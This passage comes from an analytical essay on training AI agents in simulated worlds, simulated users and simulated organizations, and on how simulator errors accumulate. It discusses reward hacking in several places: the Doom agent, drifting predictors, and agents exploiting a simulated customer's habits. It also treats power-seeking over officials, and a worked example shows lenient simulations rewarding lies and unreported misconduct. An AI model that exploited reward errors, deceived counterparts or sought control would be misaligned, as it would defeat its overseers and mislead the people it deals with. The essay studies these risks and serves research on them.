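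Search engines were the hardest environment to simulate. The best search score was 37.82, compared with 68.49 for software engineering and 70.10 for tool calls. A command's output follows largely from files and commands already in the history, but search results depend on millions of changing web pages that aren't in it. However long the simulator reasons, it has to recall the contents of those pages or make them up. In the household game, by contrast, it started with a full description of the rooms and objects.

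An institution is more like the search engine. A minister's answer depends on old promises, rivalries and private information that no prompt contains.

### From one reply to a whole episode

Both tests supply the true history before each prediction. When an agent trains in a simulation, the simulator has to continue from its own earlier replies, including the wrong ones. To measure the effect, Li, Wang and colleagues let seven agents attempt tasks inside the simulator and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They calculated

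consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate of agents acting in the real environment

In the household game, the agents succeeded in 61.5% of real episodes, and 59.2% of the replayed sequences succeeded, a ratio of 0.96. The ratios for the science game and the text adventure were 0.91 and 0.92. The web shop had a lower ratio of 0.67, with success in 30.2% of real episodes and 20.1% of replayed sequences. These simulators had learned from recordings, unlike the household game that Long and colleagues simulated by prompting a model, where successes rarely carried over to the original game.

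A low ratio can mean that simulated successes fail in reality or that the simulation produces too few successes. In the shop, the second problem was larger. The agents succeeded in 21.8% of simulated episodes, and nearly as many of the sequences worked in the original shop. The simulator's errors mostly prevented purchases that the agents could have made in the original shop, presumably because its invented search results left out the right product. When the simulation began with real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to almost 1.

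A designer could likewise give a simulated parliament the members, rules and budget of a real one. This would replace many invented facts with true ones, but the model would still generate the members' reactions.

### A limit on the accumulated error

Some arithmetic shows how quickly small errors can add up. Take an agent whose behaviour is fixed. Suppose that at each step, given the same history and action, the simulated reply differs from the real one with probability at most e. (If the real environment is itself random, e is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any set of replies.)

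Now run the agent in both worlds side by side, with the random draws paired so that the two worlds agree as often as possible. While all the replies have matched, the agent has read the same text in both worlds and takes the same action. The next replies then match with probability at least 1−e. All the replies over T steps match with probability at least (1−e)^T, and an episode in which they all match ends the same way in both worlds. Only the other episodes can end differently, so

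|success rate in simulation − success rate in reality| ≤ 1 − (1−e)^T

| Error per step (e) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |

With an error of 1% per step, the success rates can differ by up to 39 percentage points after 50 steps and 99 points after 500. To keep the difference below 5 points over 500 steps, the simulator could make at most about one error in 10,000 replies.

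The success rates differ this much only in the worst case, where every first error changes the outcome, and always in the same direction. Most errors are less damaging. For example, a wrong delivery date need not affect the price of the jars. In the web shop, about 21% of the replies did not match exactly, which would allow a difference of 69 percentage points after five steps. The actual difference between simulated and real success was about 8 points.

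A long attempt to gain influence could come closer to the worst case, because a single reply can decide the outcome. If the simulator writes that an official keeps quiet about the agent's plan when the real official would have reported it, the rest of the simulation is of little use.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a related limit for comparing any two policies. Suppose the agent can earn up to 1 point per step and effectively plans H steps ahead. A simulator with an error of at most e in every situation may rank a worse policy above a better one, but only if their true scores differ by no more than about H² × e points. With e = 1% and H = 10, this is 1 point out of a possible 10. With H = 100, it is 100 points out of a possible 100, so the limit rules nothing out. The actual mistakes may be much smaller, but the limit's growth with the square of H explains why simulators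 are safer for short tasks than for long ones.

### Training finds the errors

The simulator's error rate has to hold in the situations the agent actually gets into, which change during training, but researchers usually measure it on recordings of other agents. Li, Wang and colleagues' household simulator worked well in new rooms but less well with unfamiliar behaviour. When they trained a simulator of the science game only on episodes by GPT-4o, its consistency ratio was 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which takes more pointless actions. Training on the same number of episodes from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81.

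Training also tends to push an agent towards simulator errors that raise its reward. The simulated reward is the real reward plus an error, and reinforcement learning favours attempts in which the sum is high. Suppose all eight attempts at the jar deal would earn 0.4 in reality, but in one of them the simulated portal applies a discount twice, raising the reward to 0.9. This attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same as if it had been the only success among eight. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would be the same if the inflated reward were only 0.41.

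Training makes whatever the agent wrote before the double discount more probable. This does little harm if the slip happened by chance, because the same slip will rarely follow those words again. But if those words made the slip more likely, the agent will use them more often, cause more slips and earn more reward, which is simulator exploitation even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat.

In the classic example, described in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network on recordings of random play in a version of the video game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs from monsters across the room and scores one point per time step survived, up to 2,100. The network learned to predict a compressed form of the next image and whether the player had died. A second, very small network then learned to play entirely inside these predictions.

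The agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 steps a player making random moves survives. It had found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the title "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the simulation more random, so that a trick that relied on one precise response would often fail. With a suitable amount of randomness, the agent survived for 918 steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game, where 750 counts as solving it. With still more randomness, the real score fell to 753. The simulated score fell steadily as randomness increased, so finding the best setting required testing in the real game.

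The Doom agent could read the internal state of the network that generated its world, an advantage that language-model agents normally lack because they see only the simulator's text. The same problem still appears in language models. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, an agent proposes changes to how small language models are trained, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predicts how much each change will help, using a prompt that contains records of 100 real experiments. After 16 updates, the predictor identified the better of two proposals 72% of the time. After 128 updates with the same records, its accuracy was only 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

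The agent had moved towards proposals that the predictor overrated, while the predictor had not changed. One such proposal changed the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters, for a small model called NanoChat. The predictor forecast a clear improvement, but the change made the model worse. By update 64, the share of the agent's NanoChat proposals that included this change had risen from 30% to 79%.

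Repeatedly acting on a simulator's advice may cause similar trouble even without training. Li, Wang and colleagues let agents simulate a purchase in the web shop before making it, because purchases were final. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but only to 25.6% with up to 50. The researchers attribute the decline to repeated checks changing the history that the agent reads. More checks also give the simulator more chances to approve a bad purchase. GPT-4o, however, kept improving up to 50 checks.

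An agent that exploits a simulator's errors learns little usable skill, but its inclinations may still change. If simulated officials surrender control too easily, attempts to take control earn reward and become more frequent. The agent could then keep trying to take control from real officials, even if those attempts fail. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments measured an inclination to seek power.

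### Can an agent outgrow its simulator?

A simulator can also limit what an agent learns by describing a strategy as failing when it would work in reality. If it always does this, the agent never earns a reward for that strategy. What might be called the ceiling argument is that a simulator can reward only strategies that its information about the world shows to work, so an agent trained inside it cannot become a better strategist than that information allows. An agent that practised gaining power in a world based on history books would learn, at best, what is in those books.

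Board games show a gap in this argument. The rules of Go don't include any advice on strategy, yet DeepMind's programs discovered strong strategies by playing the game. The environment only had to apply the rules correctly to each move. Similarly, a simulator that correctly predicted how officials react to each small step might reward a long sequence of steps that nobody had planned. But the rules of Go are exact, whereas each simulated reaction may be slightly wrong, and these errors can accumulate most over a long, new sequence.

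A different reply is that judging a plan may be easier than inventing it. Yang and colleagues' work on data-science competitions provides some evidence for this. The agent and the model that predicted its scores both started as the same language model, so the predictor had no superior knowledge to pass on. Training the agent on those predictions alone still improved it.

The language-model experiments provide stronger evidence. After training, the agent, Qwen3.8-27B, made better proposals than GPT-6 Sol, the model whose predictions had served as its reward. The agent's proposals actually reduced prediction error by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, compared with 6.5 for GPT-6 Sol's. GPT-6 Sol did no better when its prompt contained 300 real experiments. The agent still reached 14.8 in a version of the method with a fixed set of 200 records, so the new experiments that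 the main version used during training could explain only part of its lead.

The strict ceiling argument is therefore wrong, since an agent can become better at a task than the model that judges it, even if that judge is wrong about a third of the pairs it compares. But a weaker version still holds. Yang and colleagues proved that when a predictor has a consistent bias, their guarantee on the agent's final performance includes a loss that more training does not reduce. This does not prove that every biased predictor holds an agent back, but in their experiments, training on predictions alone produced a weaker agent than training on real scores.

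Political plans are also harder to judge than these proposals. The predictor can read a data-science program, which contains most of what determines its score. The success of a plan to win over a company's board depends on the directors' reactions, which the predictor can't read in the plan. A plan that describes allies as loyal reads just as well when they are about to defect. Yang and colleagues' method requires the reward to be predictable from what the agent produces, but a plan's persuasiveness is weak evidence that it will succeed.

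### Writing the world as code

One fix is to have a language model write the world once, as a program, instead of improvising every reply. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 produce 1,000 such worlds, including shops, travel services and financial applications. For each world, GPT-5 first wrote ten tasks that a user might want done. It then designed a database for those tasks, filled it with sample records, and wrote the tools an agent uses to read and change them. Finally, it wrote code that compares the database before and after an episode. If a program crashed, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again, up to five times. The average world has about 2,000 lines of code and 35 tools, and costs 57 cents to generate.

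In such a world, the hold on the 1,000 jars is a row in a table, which stays there until something changes it.

Wang and colleagues trained agents of three sizes in 526 of these worlds. For comparison, they trained other agents on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 writing every reply. The table shows the results on BFCLv3, a test of correct tool use, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company.

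| Test and agent size (parameters) | Untrained | GPT-5 as simulator | Worlds written as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, 4 billion | 54.9 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3, 8 billion | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3, 14 billion | 61.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench, 4 billion | 15.8 | 13.7 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench, 8 billion | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench, 14 billion | 36.7 | 31.4 | 39.0 |

In all six comparisons, the agent trained in the coded world did better than the one trained in GPT-5's simulation. In three of them, practice in the simulation left the agent worse than before. By contrast, Li, Inan and colleagues found that a prompted simulator trained a better agent for office tasks than the real software did.

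Better grading may explain much of the coded worlds' advantage, which Wang and colleagues attribute to consistency. Each coded world has a database, so code can list exactly what the agent changed, and the AI judge used this list. When the judge had only the agent's transcript, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 55.5 on BFCLv3 instead of 65.9, even though it had trained in the same coded worlds. Agents of the other two sizes also fell to roughly the level of those trained in GPT-5's simulation.

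Worlds written as programs contain errors too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined 100 of them and found bugs in 83, which made about one task in nine impossible. An agent can exploit a bug more reliably than it can exploit a simulator's habit. But a bug is easier to fix once a programmer notices the exploit, because the programmer can find and correct the faulty line, while a language model's habit of making simulated suppliers give in can't be traced to a line of code.

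The method also covers only applications that store and change records. Wang and colleagues left out web search and other information retrieval, the tasks that language models simulate worst. Agents that trained in only 10 worlds became much worse at other tasks, while those that trained in 100 improved and those that trained in 526 improved more.

Code could represent the voting thresholds, terms of office, budgets and share ownership in a political world, because these already follow written rules. A database could record who had promised what to whom, and code could check whether the agent really controlled a majority of the votes. But no written rule determines how a director responds to flattery or a threat. The designer would have to leave this to a language model, which brings back the problem of invented facts and accumulating errors, or invent a formula, as *E-Commerce Bench* does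 for its suppliers. An agent trained against a formula learns the designer's theory of politics, including its mistakes. To keep the agent from memorizing one theory, the designer would need many institutions with different formulas, and some evidence that real institutions fall within their range.

### Correcting predictions with real outcomes

The other repair keeps the language model but checks some of its predictions against reality, as Yang and colleagues did for the data-science competitions. Their method, WMRL, adjusts the predicted scores with a curve fitted to pairs of predicted and real scores. It also tracks the error that remains after this adjustment. If that error grows, WMRL gives more weight to the groups with real scores, and training gradually returns to using real scores alone. Compared with mixing real and predicted scores without correction, the extra weight alone raised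 the 9-billion-parameter agent by 1.2 percentile points, the curve alone by 2.6, and both together by 4.8.

The curve can correct a predictor that scores mediocre programs too high. But it must never fall as the predicted score rises, so if the predictor ranks a bad program above a good one, the curve cannot put the good one first. The agent can learn the right order only from the groups with real scores.

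LM2LM, the method in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, can correct the predictor's ranking itself because it gives the predictor new information. At three points during training, it ran the agent's highest-rated proposals as real experiments and added the results to the predictor's prompt. The predictor then stayed above chance, choosing the better of two proposals at least 61% of the time. After the first round of experiments showed that the optimizer change was harmful, the share of NanoChat proposals containing it fell to 8%, compared with 79% under the fixed predictor.

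Testing the proposals that the predictor rated highest gave an average improvement of 17.1, compared with 10.8 when the same number of experiments were chosen at random. Real tests help most at the top of the list because training is about to reinforce any overrated proposal there. The whole run needed 200 real experiments, including the initial 100, and cost about $56,000. Running a real experiment for every proposal in a training run of similar size could cost over $16 million.

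History offers far more than two hundred elections, boardroom battles and coups, and their outcomes could serve as a predictor's initial records. But these records cover only the strategies that people chose, under widely varying circumstances, and it is seldom possible to tell from them what another strategy would have achieved. The LM2LM experiments also suggest that such records would be useful only for a time. With a fixed set, the predictor's guidance was good at first but later became misleading. A designer who had only historical records might get some useful training from them but couldn't tell when to stop, since the predicted rewards would keep rising.

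New outcomes would be scarce, and they would also go out of date because people adapt. A training recipe that improves a language model today will still improve it next month, but a rival who has fallen for a tactic once will be ready for it the next time. A simulator that has just learned that the tactic works will then be wrong. Robert Lucas described the same problem in economic policy in 1976, in what is now called the Lucas critique. He argued that a policy based on a model of people's past behaviour can fail because people change their behaviour in response to the policy.

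Real outcomes are easier to get for small steps. A company can record the replies to thousands of sales emails or minor contract offers and use them to correct its simulated customers and suppliers. To correct a simulated struggle for power the way that worked best for LM2LM, the developer would have to take the plans with the highest predicted chance of success and carry them out against a real institution.

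## Simulated users, colleagues and organizations

The supplier's sales representative is harder to simulate than the supplier's ordering portal. The portal's report of 1,400 jars can be checked against the warehouse records, but there is no record of whether a real representative would also have turned down $1.40 a jar. A real one might answer differently from one day to the next. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models as simulators, treats simulated users as a separate subject because people act on preferences, vary a good deal and leave much of what they want unsaid.

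### Building a simulated person

A user simulator is usually a general-purpose language model with a long prompt. *LOGIGEN*, which trains agents on simulated business software, includes a complete example prompt for a portal where employees book work trips. The persona is a company director who likes to understand all the options before acting. The private goal is to add a backup flight and a backup hotel to a trip for a board meeting. The flight should be in business class and cost under $500, because directors need no approval below that price. The prompt also lists what the director doesn't know, such as the flight codes, and instructs the model to mention the hotel only after the agent has booked the flight and offered further help.

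The same general rules apply to every simulated user. The model must write one message at a time, reveal only what the current step requires, and never make up a missing fact such as an order number. When the goal is met, it sends an agreed stop signal. The episode also ends if the conversation strays too far from the task to recover, or after 50 turns.

For the jars, the persona might be an experienced representative who dislikes being rushed. Her private goal would be to get the highest price she can above $1.20 without losing the customer, and she would end the conversation after reaching a deal or receiving a third insulting offer. The agent sees her messages but never this prompt.

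A user simulator works in the same way as a world simulator, but instead of supplying facts, such as how many jars are left, it has to supply what a person wants, believes and will put up with. The prompt may give the representative's lowest price, but it can't cover how she reacts to every bluff, delay or compliment. The model fills these gaps with its own habits, and developers have trained most chat models to be helpful.

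### Simulated customers and real ones

Customer service is convenient for measuring the difference because researchers can hire people to play the customer. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, has 165 tasks from an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer, and code checks the database at the end. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer instead, three per task. They used the same agent, GPT-5.2, throughout and compared the people with 31 simulators. The table shows how often certain features occurred in the customers' messages when people or GPT-4o played the customer.

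| Feature of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short message | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Real customers were more likely to accuse the agent or complain that a fee was ridiculous, while simulated customers politely suggested trying something else. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at the start, while real customers let the agent ask.

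For each feature, Zhou and colleagues calculated

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h)

where m is the simulator's rate and h the human rate. For GPT-4o's politeness this gives 48 out of 100. They combined such scores with measures of how often the agent succeeded and how the customers rated it. On the resulting index, one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except among OpenAI's GPT models.

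These differences made the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap for newer models: 63.6% with people and 82.4 to 84.4% with three leading simulators. They name GPT-5.5 as the agent, but their human figure matches the one Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If they reused that figure, part of the larger gap comes from a better agent.

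Zhou and colleagues also asked the human and simulated customers to rate the agent, and they describe the simulated feedback as uniformly more positive. Their detailed results for GPT-5.1 are more mixed. On scales with three to five options, it rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher, but it rated task completion 0.15 points lower. People's judgments also differed from the results of the executable check. They said that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check were successful, and that a third of those that passed were at best partly successful. Some of this disagreement may come from faults that later audits found in the benchmark.

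Zhou and colleagues told a GPT-5-mini simulator to behave more like a person, using a persona based on their findings. On 50 tasks, some features moved closer to the human rates, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Which people does a simulator resemble?

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench with four user simulators and the same agent, GPT-4o. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and in 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This gap of about 9 percentage points is large enough to change how agents rank, although the benchmark may have been in the newer simulator's training data.

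The researchers then chose 18 tasks for a study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In five simulated runs each, three of the tasks had never succeeded, three had succeeded once, and so on up to three that always succeeded. They measured the mismatch as

E = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where sᵢ is the success rate with simulated customers at difficulty level i, hᵢ the rate with people, and wᵢ the share of the human conversations at that level. On the tasks that always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On those that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0% of them. The gaps are 30.8 and 21.0 points, and across all six levels E was 15.1. The overall success rate with Americans was 45.2%, close to the simulated average of 50% for these 18 tasks, because the errors partly cancelled out.

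Chance explains some of this pattern, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row may just have been unlucky and will tend to do better in any new test. But it doesn't explain why the simulator matched some groups of customers better than others. For white speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time and E was 11.7. For Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time and E was 20.3. Among participants aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time for the first group and 33.4% for the second. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries, but the simulator matched young Indian participants about as badly as young speakers of African American Vernacular English.

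An agent trained with such a simulator would practise mainly on customers who communicate like the people the simulator imitates best. If the agent later needed support from a whole workforce or electorate, it would be better prepared to deal with some people than with others.

### Training on simulated people, testing on real ones

Unlike these comparisons, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent learns from simulated people. The study trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulator. All the simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One was only prompted to play a user with a given aim, while another had been trained to predict what real users wrote next in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Two AI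 judges scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the assistants learned from these scores through GRPO.

In the final test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two assistants. Over at least five turns, they compared the two replies side by side and picked the better one each time. The table compares their choices with the judges' scores, converted to a scale of 100.

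| Assistant | Judges' score with the role-playing simulator | Judges' score with the simulator fitted to real users | People who preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points, but people liked it no better than the untrained one (the 95% confidence interval for its win rate was 46.5 to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the fitted simulator beat the untrained one 58.1% of the time (54.3 to 61.8%) and the role-play-trained one 57.3% of the time (53.4 to 61.1%). These gains are moderate, but they come from the simulated users, because the judges, scoring rules and starting model were the same.

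Testing the role-play-trained assistant with the other simulator revealed part of the problem, because its gain shrank from 20 points to 12. People noticed no gain, so the fitted simulator, the judges, or both were too generous.

A larger automatic test, which used checklists for 1,024 real conversations, helps to explain the difference. The fitted simulator's advantage was biggest in creative writing, where the assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with role-play. There was no significant difference in maths and programming. A simulated person's faults matter most when success depends on the other person's wishes rather than on finding a right answer. Prompting the simulator with varied personas closed about half the gap. Using a bigger model significantly improved results for the fitted simulator but not for role-play.

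Phan and colleagues built a more difficult simulator. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on human conversations and on notes in which users explained why they had written each message and what they thought of the reply. They then trained it to imitate 13 awkward habits of real users, such as judging by criteria they don't reveal, gradually changing their demands, and refusing to answer clarifying questions. Agents trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 over eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5. They did better with each of nine simulators not used in their training. However, all nine were language models, and the results of Suh and colleagues suggest that progress with simulators can overstate progress with people.

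User simulators can also game their own training, as the Qwen team's world simulator did. *OdysSim* (2026), which describes a family of simulators trained partly on AI judges' scores, reports attempts to game the judge in about 20 to 25% of outputs. A detector and a penalty brought the rate close to zero.

### One customer, too predictable

In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the assistant could have exploited the simulated users, the AI judges or both. The experiment in *LOGIGEN* removes the judges. Code compares the business's database with a target state and computes

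progress = 1 − (rows that still differ from the target) / (rows that differed at the start)

Under this scheme, the agent loses reward if it undoes progress or attempts to break a business rule, which the database rejects. Full success requires an exact match with the target, and a convincing conversation earns no reward if the agent books the wrong flight. But only the simulated customer knows which flight to book, so the agent can still gain by finding easy ways to extract this information.

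The LOGIGEN team trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer both times. They varied only the simulator's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choice is. At a temperature of T, the probability of each possible next token is proportional to

(its probability at temperature 1)^(1/T)

Suppose the customer answers a question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises both probabilities to the tenth power and rescales them to sum to 1, so the customer says "yes" 98% of the time. One agent trained with customers at temperature 0.1 and the other at temperature 1.

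The agent with the predictable customers learned faster and earned more reward throughout training than the agent with the more varied customers. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the test, the first agent continued to do well. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, its performance rose and then fell. In the shop tasks, it peaked after about 600 to 700 updates and then dropped sharply, although its training reward showed no sign of the decline. The agent with the more varied customers held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other agent.

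The team concluded that the first agent had learned phrasings that reliably drew hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. The curves don't prove this, since an agent that had got used to one narrow style of customer would show much the same decline. In either case, the agent had adapted to the simulated people. The database check was the same for both agents and worked correctly, but it could not show whether the agent's methods would work with anyone else.

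The remedy resembles the one Ha and Schmidhuber used in Doom, where a more random simulation made the agent's tricks unreliable. But randomness only varies the words and decisions a model might produce, so a model that nearly always forgives a lie will still do so at temperature 1. Switching to GPT-4.1 exposed habits peculiar to DeepSeek-V3.2, but it could not have revealed a habit that both models share, such as excessive patience, and the experiment included no human customers.

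### Why agreeable people teach the wrong tactics

Simulated people who are too easy on the agent cause problems when they inflate the success of some tactics more than others. Uniform inflation need not do any harm, because GRPO compares attempts with each other. If every tactic worked 20 percentage points more often in simulation than in reality, the better tactics would still score higher.

Suppose the candle maker's agent can either explain its budget honestly or invent a cheaper offer from a rival supplier. With real representatives, honesty gets a good price 40% of the time and the invented offer 20%, because many representatives ask to see the offer. With simulated representatives, who rarely ask, honesty works 60% of the time and the invented offer 80%. If the agent uses both tactics equally often, the average reward in simulation is 0.7. The invented offer earns 0.1 more than that,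 so training makes the agent lie more. With real representatives, the average is 0.3 and honesty earns 0.1 more, so training would push the agent equally strongly toward honesty.

Politeness could easily produce errors of this kind. If a simulated customer changes the subject instead of complaining, the agent gets no sign that annoying people does harm. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that agents can exploit a simulator's sycophancy, its tendency to agree even with mistakes, and so learn to win its approval instead of doing the task. An agent that seeks influence could similarly learn to rely on flattery, pressure or confident claims of authority because nobody objected to them in training.

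Language models also differ from people in which arguments they judge persuasive. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared the two groups' judgments of whether an argument would change someone's mind. The models' agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.079 and 0.178, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance gave 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.178 would mean about 59% agreement. Models and people recognized the same strongest signs of a persuasive argument, but the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They also preferred arguments that stayed close to the topic and were neatly formatted. An agent that practised on these models might learn to send a well-organized memo with impressive references to someone whom a personal appeal would have persuaded.

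Real people also learn to resist persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who completed an exercise in how language models work had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI agent than a control group. If the agent persuaded half of the control group, for example, it would persuade about 37% of the people who did the exercise. A simulator with fixed parameters doesn't learn between episodes, so a tactic that works on it early in training will keep working.

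But simulated people can also be harder to deal with than real ones. On the hardest tasks, Seshadri and colleagues' agent did better with real people. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), persuaders tried to change a target's choice between policies. Human persuaders succeeded more often with people than with a bot that chose by a simple rule of rational self-interest. OpenAI's o3 model did not beat chance with the bot when it had to find out the target's views for itself, but it did with people. One possible reason is that people were more cooperative in conversation. An agent that practices on stubborn simulated targets could therefore learn to neglect simple approaches that would work on real people.

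Some designers separate a person's beliefs from the words that express them. The simulator in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) splits each of the persuader's messages into individual claims and uses them to update a network of probabilities before writing a reply. The project also collected conversations with 171 people, in which language models shifted opinions more than control conversations did. In this design, a language model's tendency to be agreeable no longer determines whether the simulated person changes their mind. However, the agent trains against the designer's theory of persuasion, much as it would in a political world written as code.

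### From one person to an organization

An agent that wanted influence inside the supplier's company would have to deal with many people at once. Suppose it tells the sales representative that the candle maker's budget is almost gone, and tells her manager that orders are about to double. Each story might work in a separate conversation. But in a real company, the two may talk to each other and notice the contradiction. Beyond losing the deal, the agent may then find that they warn the finance department, search old emails for other lies or refuse all further business.

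To reproduce this, a simulation has to track what each employee knows. It can give each employee a separate memory, a private goal and access to only some of the files, and let employees talk to each other when the agent isn't there. If a single model writes all the employees from one shared history, that history includes everyone's secrets, and the model may let a character act on something that character never learned. The employees also need reasons to oppose each other, such as competing for the same promotion, and the means to investigate and retaliate.

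Small errors in simulating individuals can become large errors in simulating a group. Suppose the agent does something improper in front of 100 colleagues, and each independently reports it with probability q. The chance that nobody reports it is (1−q)^100. If q is 5% in reality, the agent goes unreported 0.6% of the time. If the simulated colleagues are more forgiving and q is only 1%, it goes unreported 37% of the time, which is often enough for training to reinforce a tactic that would almost never work in the real company.

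Getting the average right would not solve this. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites reviews that found simulated people tend to converge on an "average persona". If 99 of the 100 colleagues never report anything and one auditor always does, the average probability is still 1%, but the agent gets caught every time. In general, if colleagues act independently and their average probability of reporting stays the same, the agent's chance of escaping is greatest when they are all equally likely to report (by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means). An organization full of average people therefore makes misconduct look safer than it is. Real colleagues don't act independently, though, since a rumour can prompt many reports at once and fear of a powerful manager can prevent all of them.

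### What simulated organizations have been checked against

Simulated workplaces of 2025 and 2026 differ widely in how much of this they include. *MiniCorp* (2026) describes two earlier designs. TheAgentCompany gives an agent real office software but scripted colleagues, and EnterpriseArena tests whether an agent can keep a company running for 132 months in an abstract financial model. *AutoBuddy* (2026) generates a company whose employees have dated roles and access rights. The agent sees documents and colleagues' requests, and code works out the correct outcome from the company's rules. In one example, a laboratory finishes three training runs but allows comparisons only between runs that used the same data. The software rejects a company if any task refers to a document that the software cannot trace to an exact version. This guarantees consistent records but provides little evidence about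 whether the simulated colleagues behave like real ones.

Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, simulated a software company with 15 employees, three levels of hierarchy and three departments for a whole year. The boss's annual goals became quarterly, monthly and weekly plans, and the results of finished tasks fed into later ones. The researchers checked this company in several ways:

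- They compared how the work was spread over 11 roles with a distribution that experts considered sensible.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the plans into checklists and estimated how much the employees had completed. The best simulation finished 92.7% of the monthly items, 81.9% of them within the month. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a relative of the evaluator, which may have helped its score.
- They introduced outside events and looked at the reaction. A new government policy, for instance, led to more work on compliance.
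- People audited samples of the output.

These tests show that the company stayed organized and reacted plausibly, but none compared it with a real company's records. Zhu and colleagues call their settings simplified abstractions and propose better measures of behavioural and economic validity for future work. They also simulated a government agency with about 100 employees, which completed 86% of its tasks. That figure measures cooperative work, while a struggle for control depends on employees who stall, leak or refuse.

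Wider reviews suggest that weak validation is common. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg, found that studies of simulated societies had not dealt with validation adequately. It also argues that language models may make the problem worse, because it is hard to trace why a simulated person did something. More than a year later, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* still describes validation methods as "nascent". But it mentions a simulated social network that researchers checked against real social-media records, comparing both individuals' next actions and overall patterns. So simulations can be compared with real groups when those groups leave detailed public records.

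A stricter test would be to change something in the simulated organization and check whether the effect matches a known one. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) proposes doing this with simulated employees and documented policy changes at real organizations. It also proposes comparing the simulated employees' moods and attitudes with data from real staff, including how much these vary and how slowly they change. A simulation that correctly predicted the effects of a new bonus scheme or a ban on remote work would deserve more trust than one that only produced a year of believable emails.

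Such a test would have only incomplete records of attempts to gain power. Companies document reorganizations and pay changes, but an employee who quietly accumulates control tends to leave a record only if someone notices. Researchers who fitted their simulated colleagues to investigations and scandals would be using mostly failed attempts, and would have little evidence of how often colleagues noticed nothing.

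## AI judges as the source of reward

An agent can learn from a simulated company's emails, even a year's worth, only after something converts them into a reward. When a calculation from prices isn't enough, developers often have an AI judge score them using a rubric. Training then pushes the agent towards whatever the judge scores highly.

### One grading step

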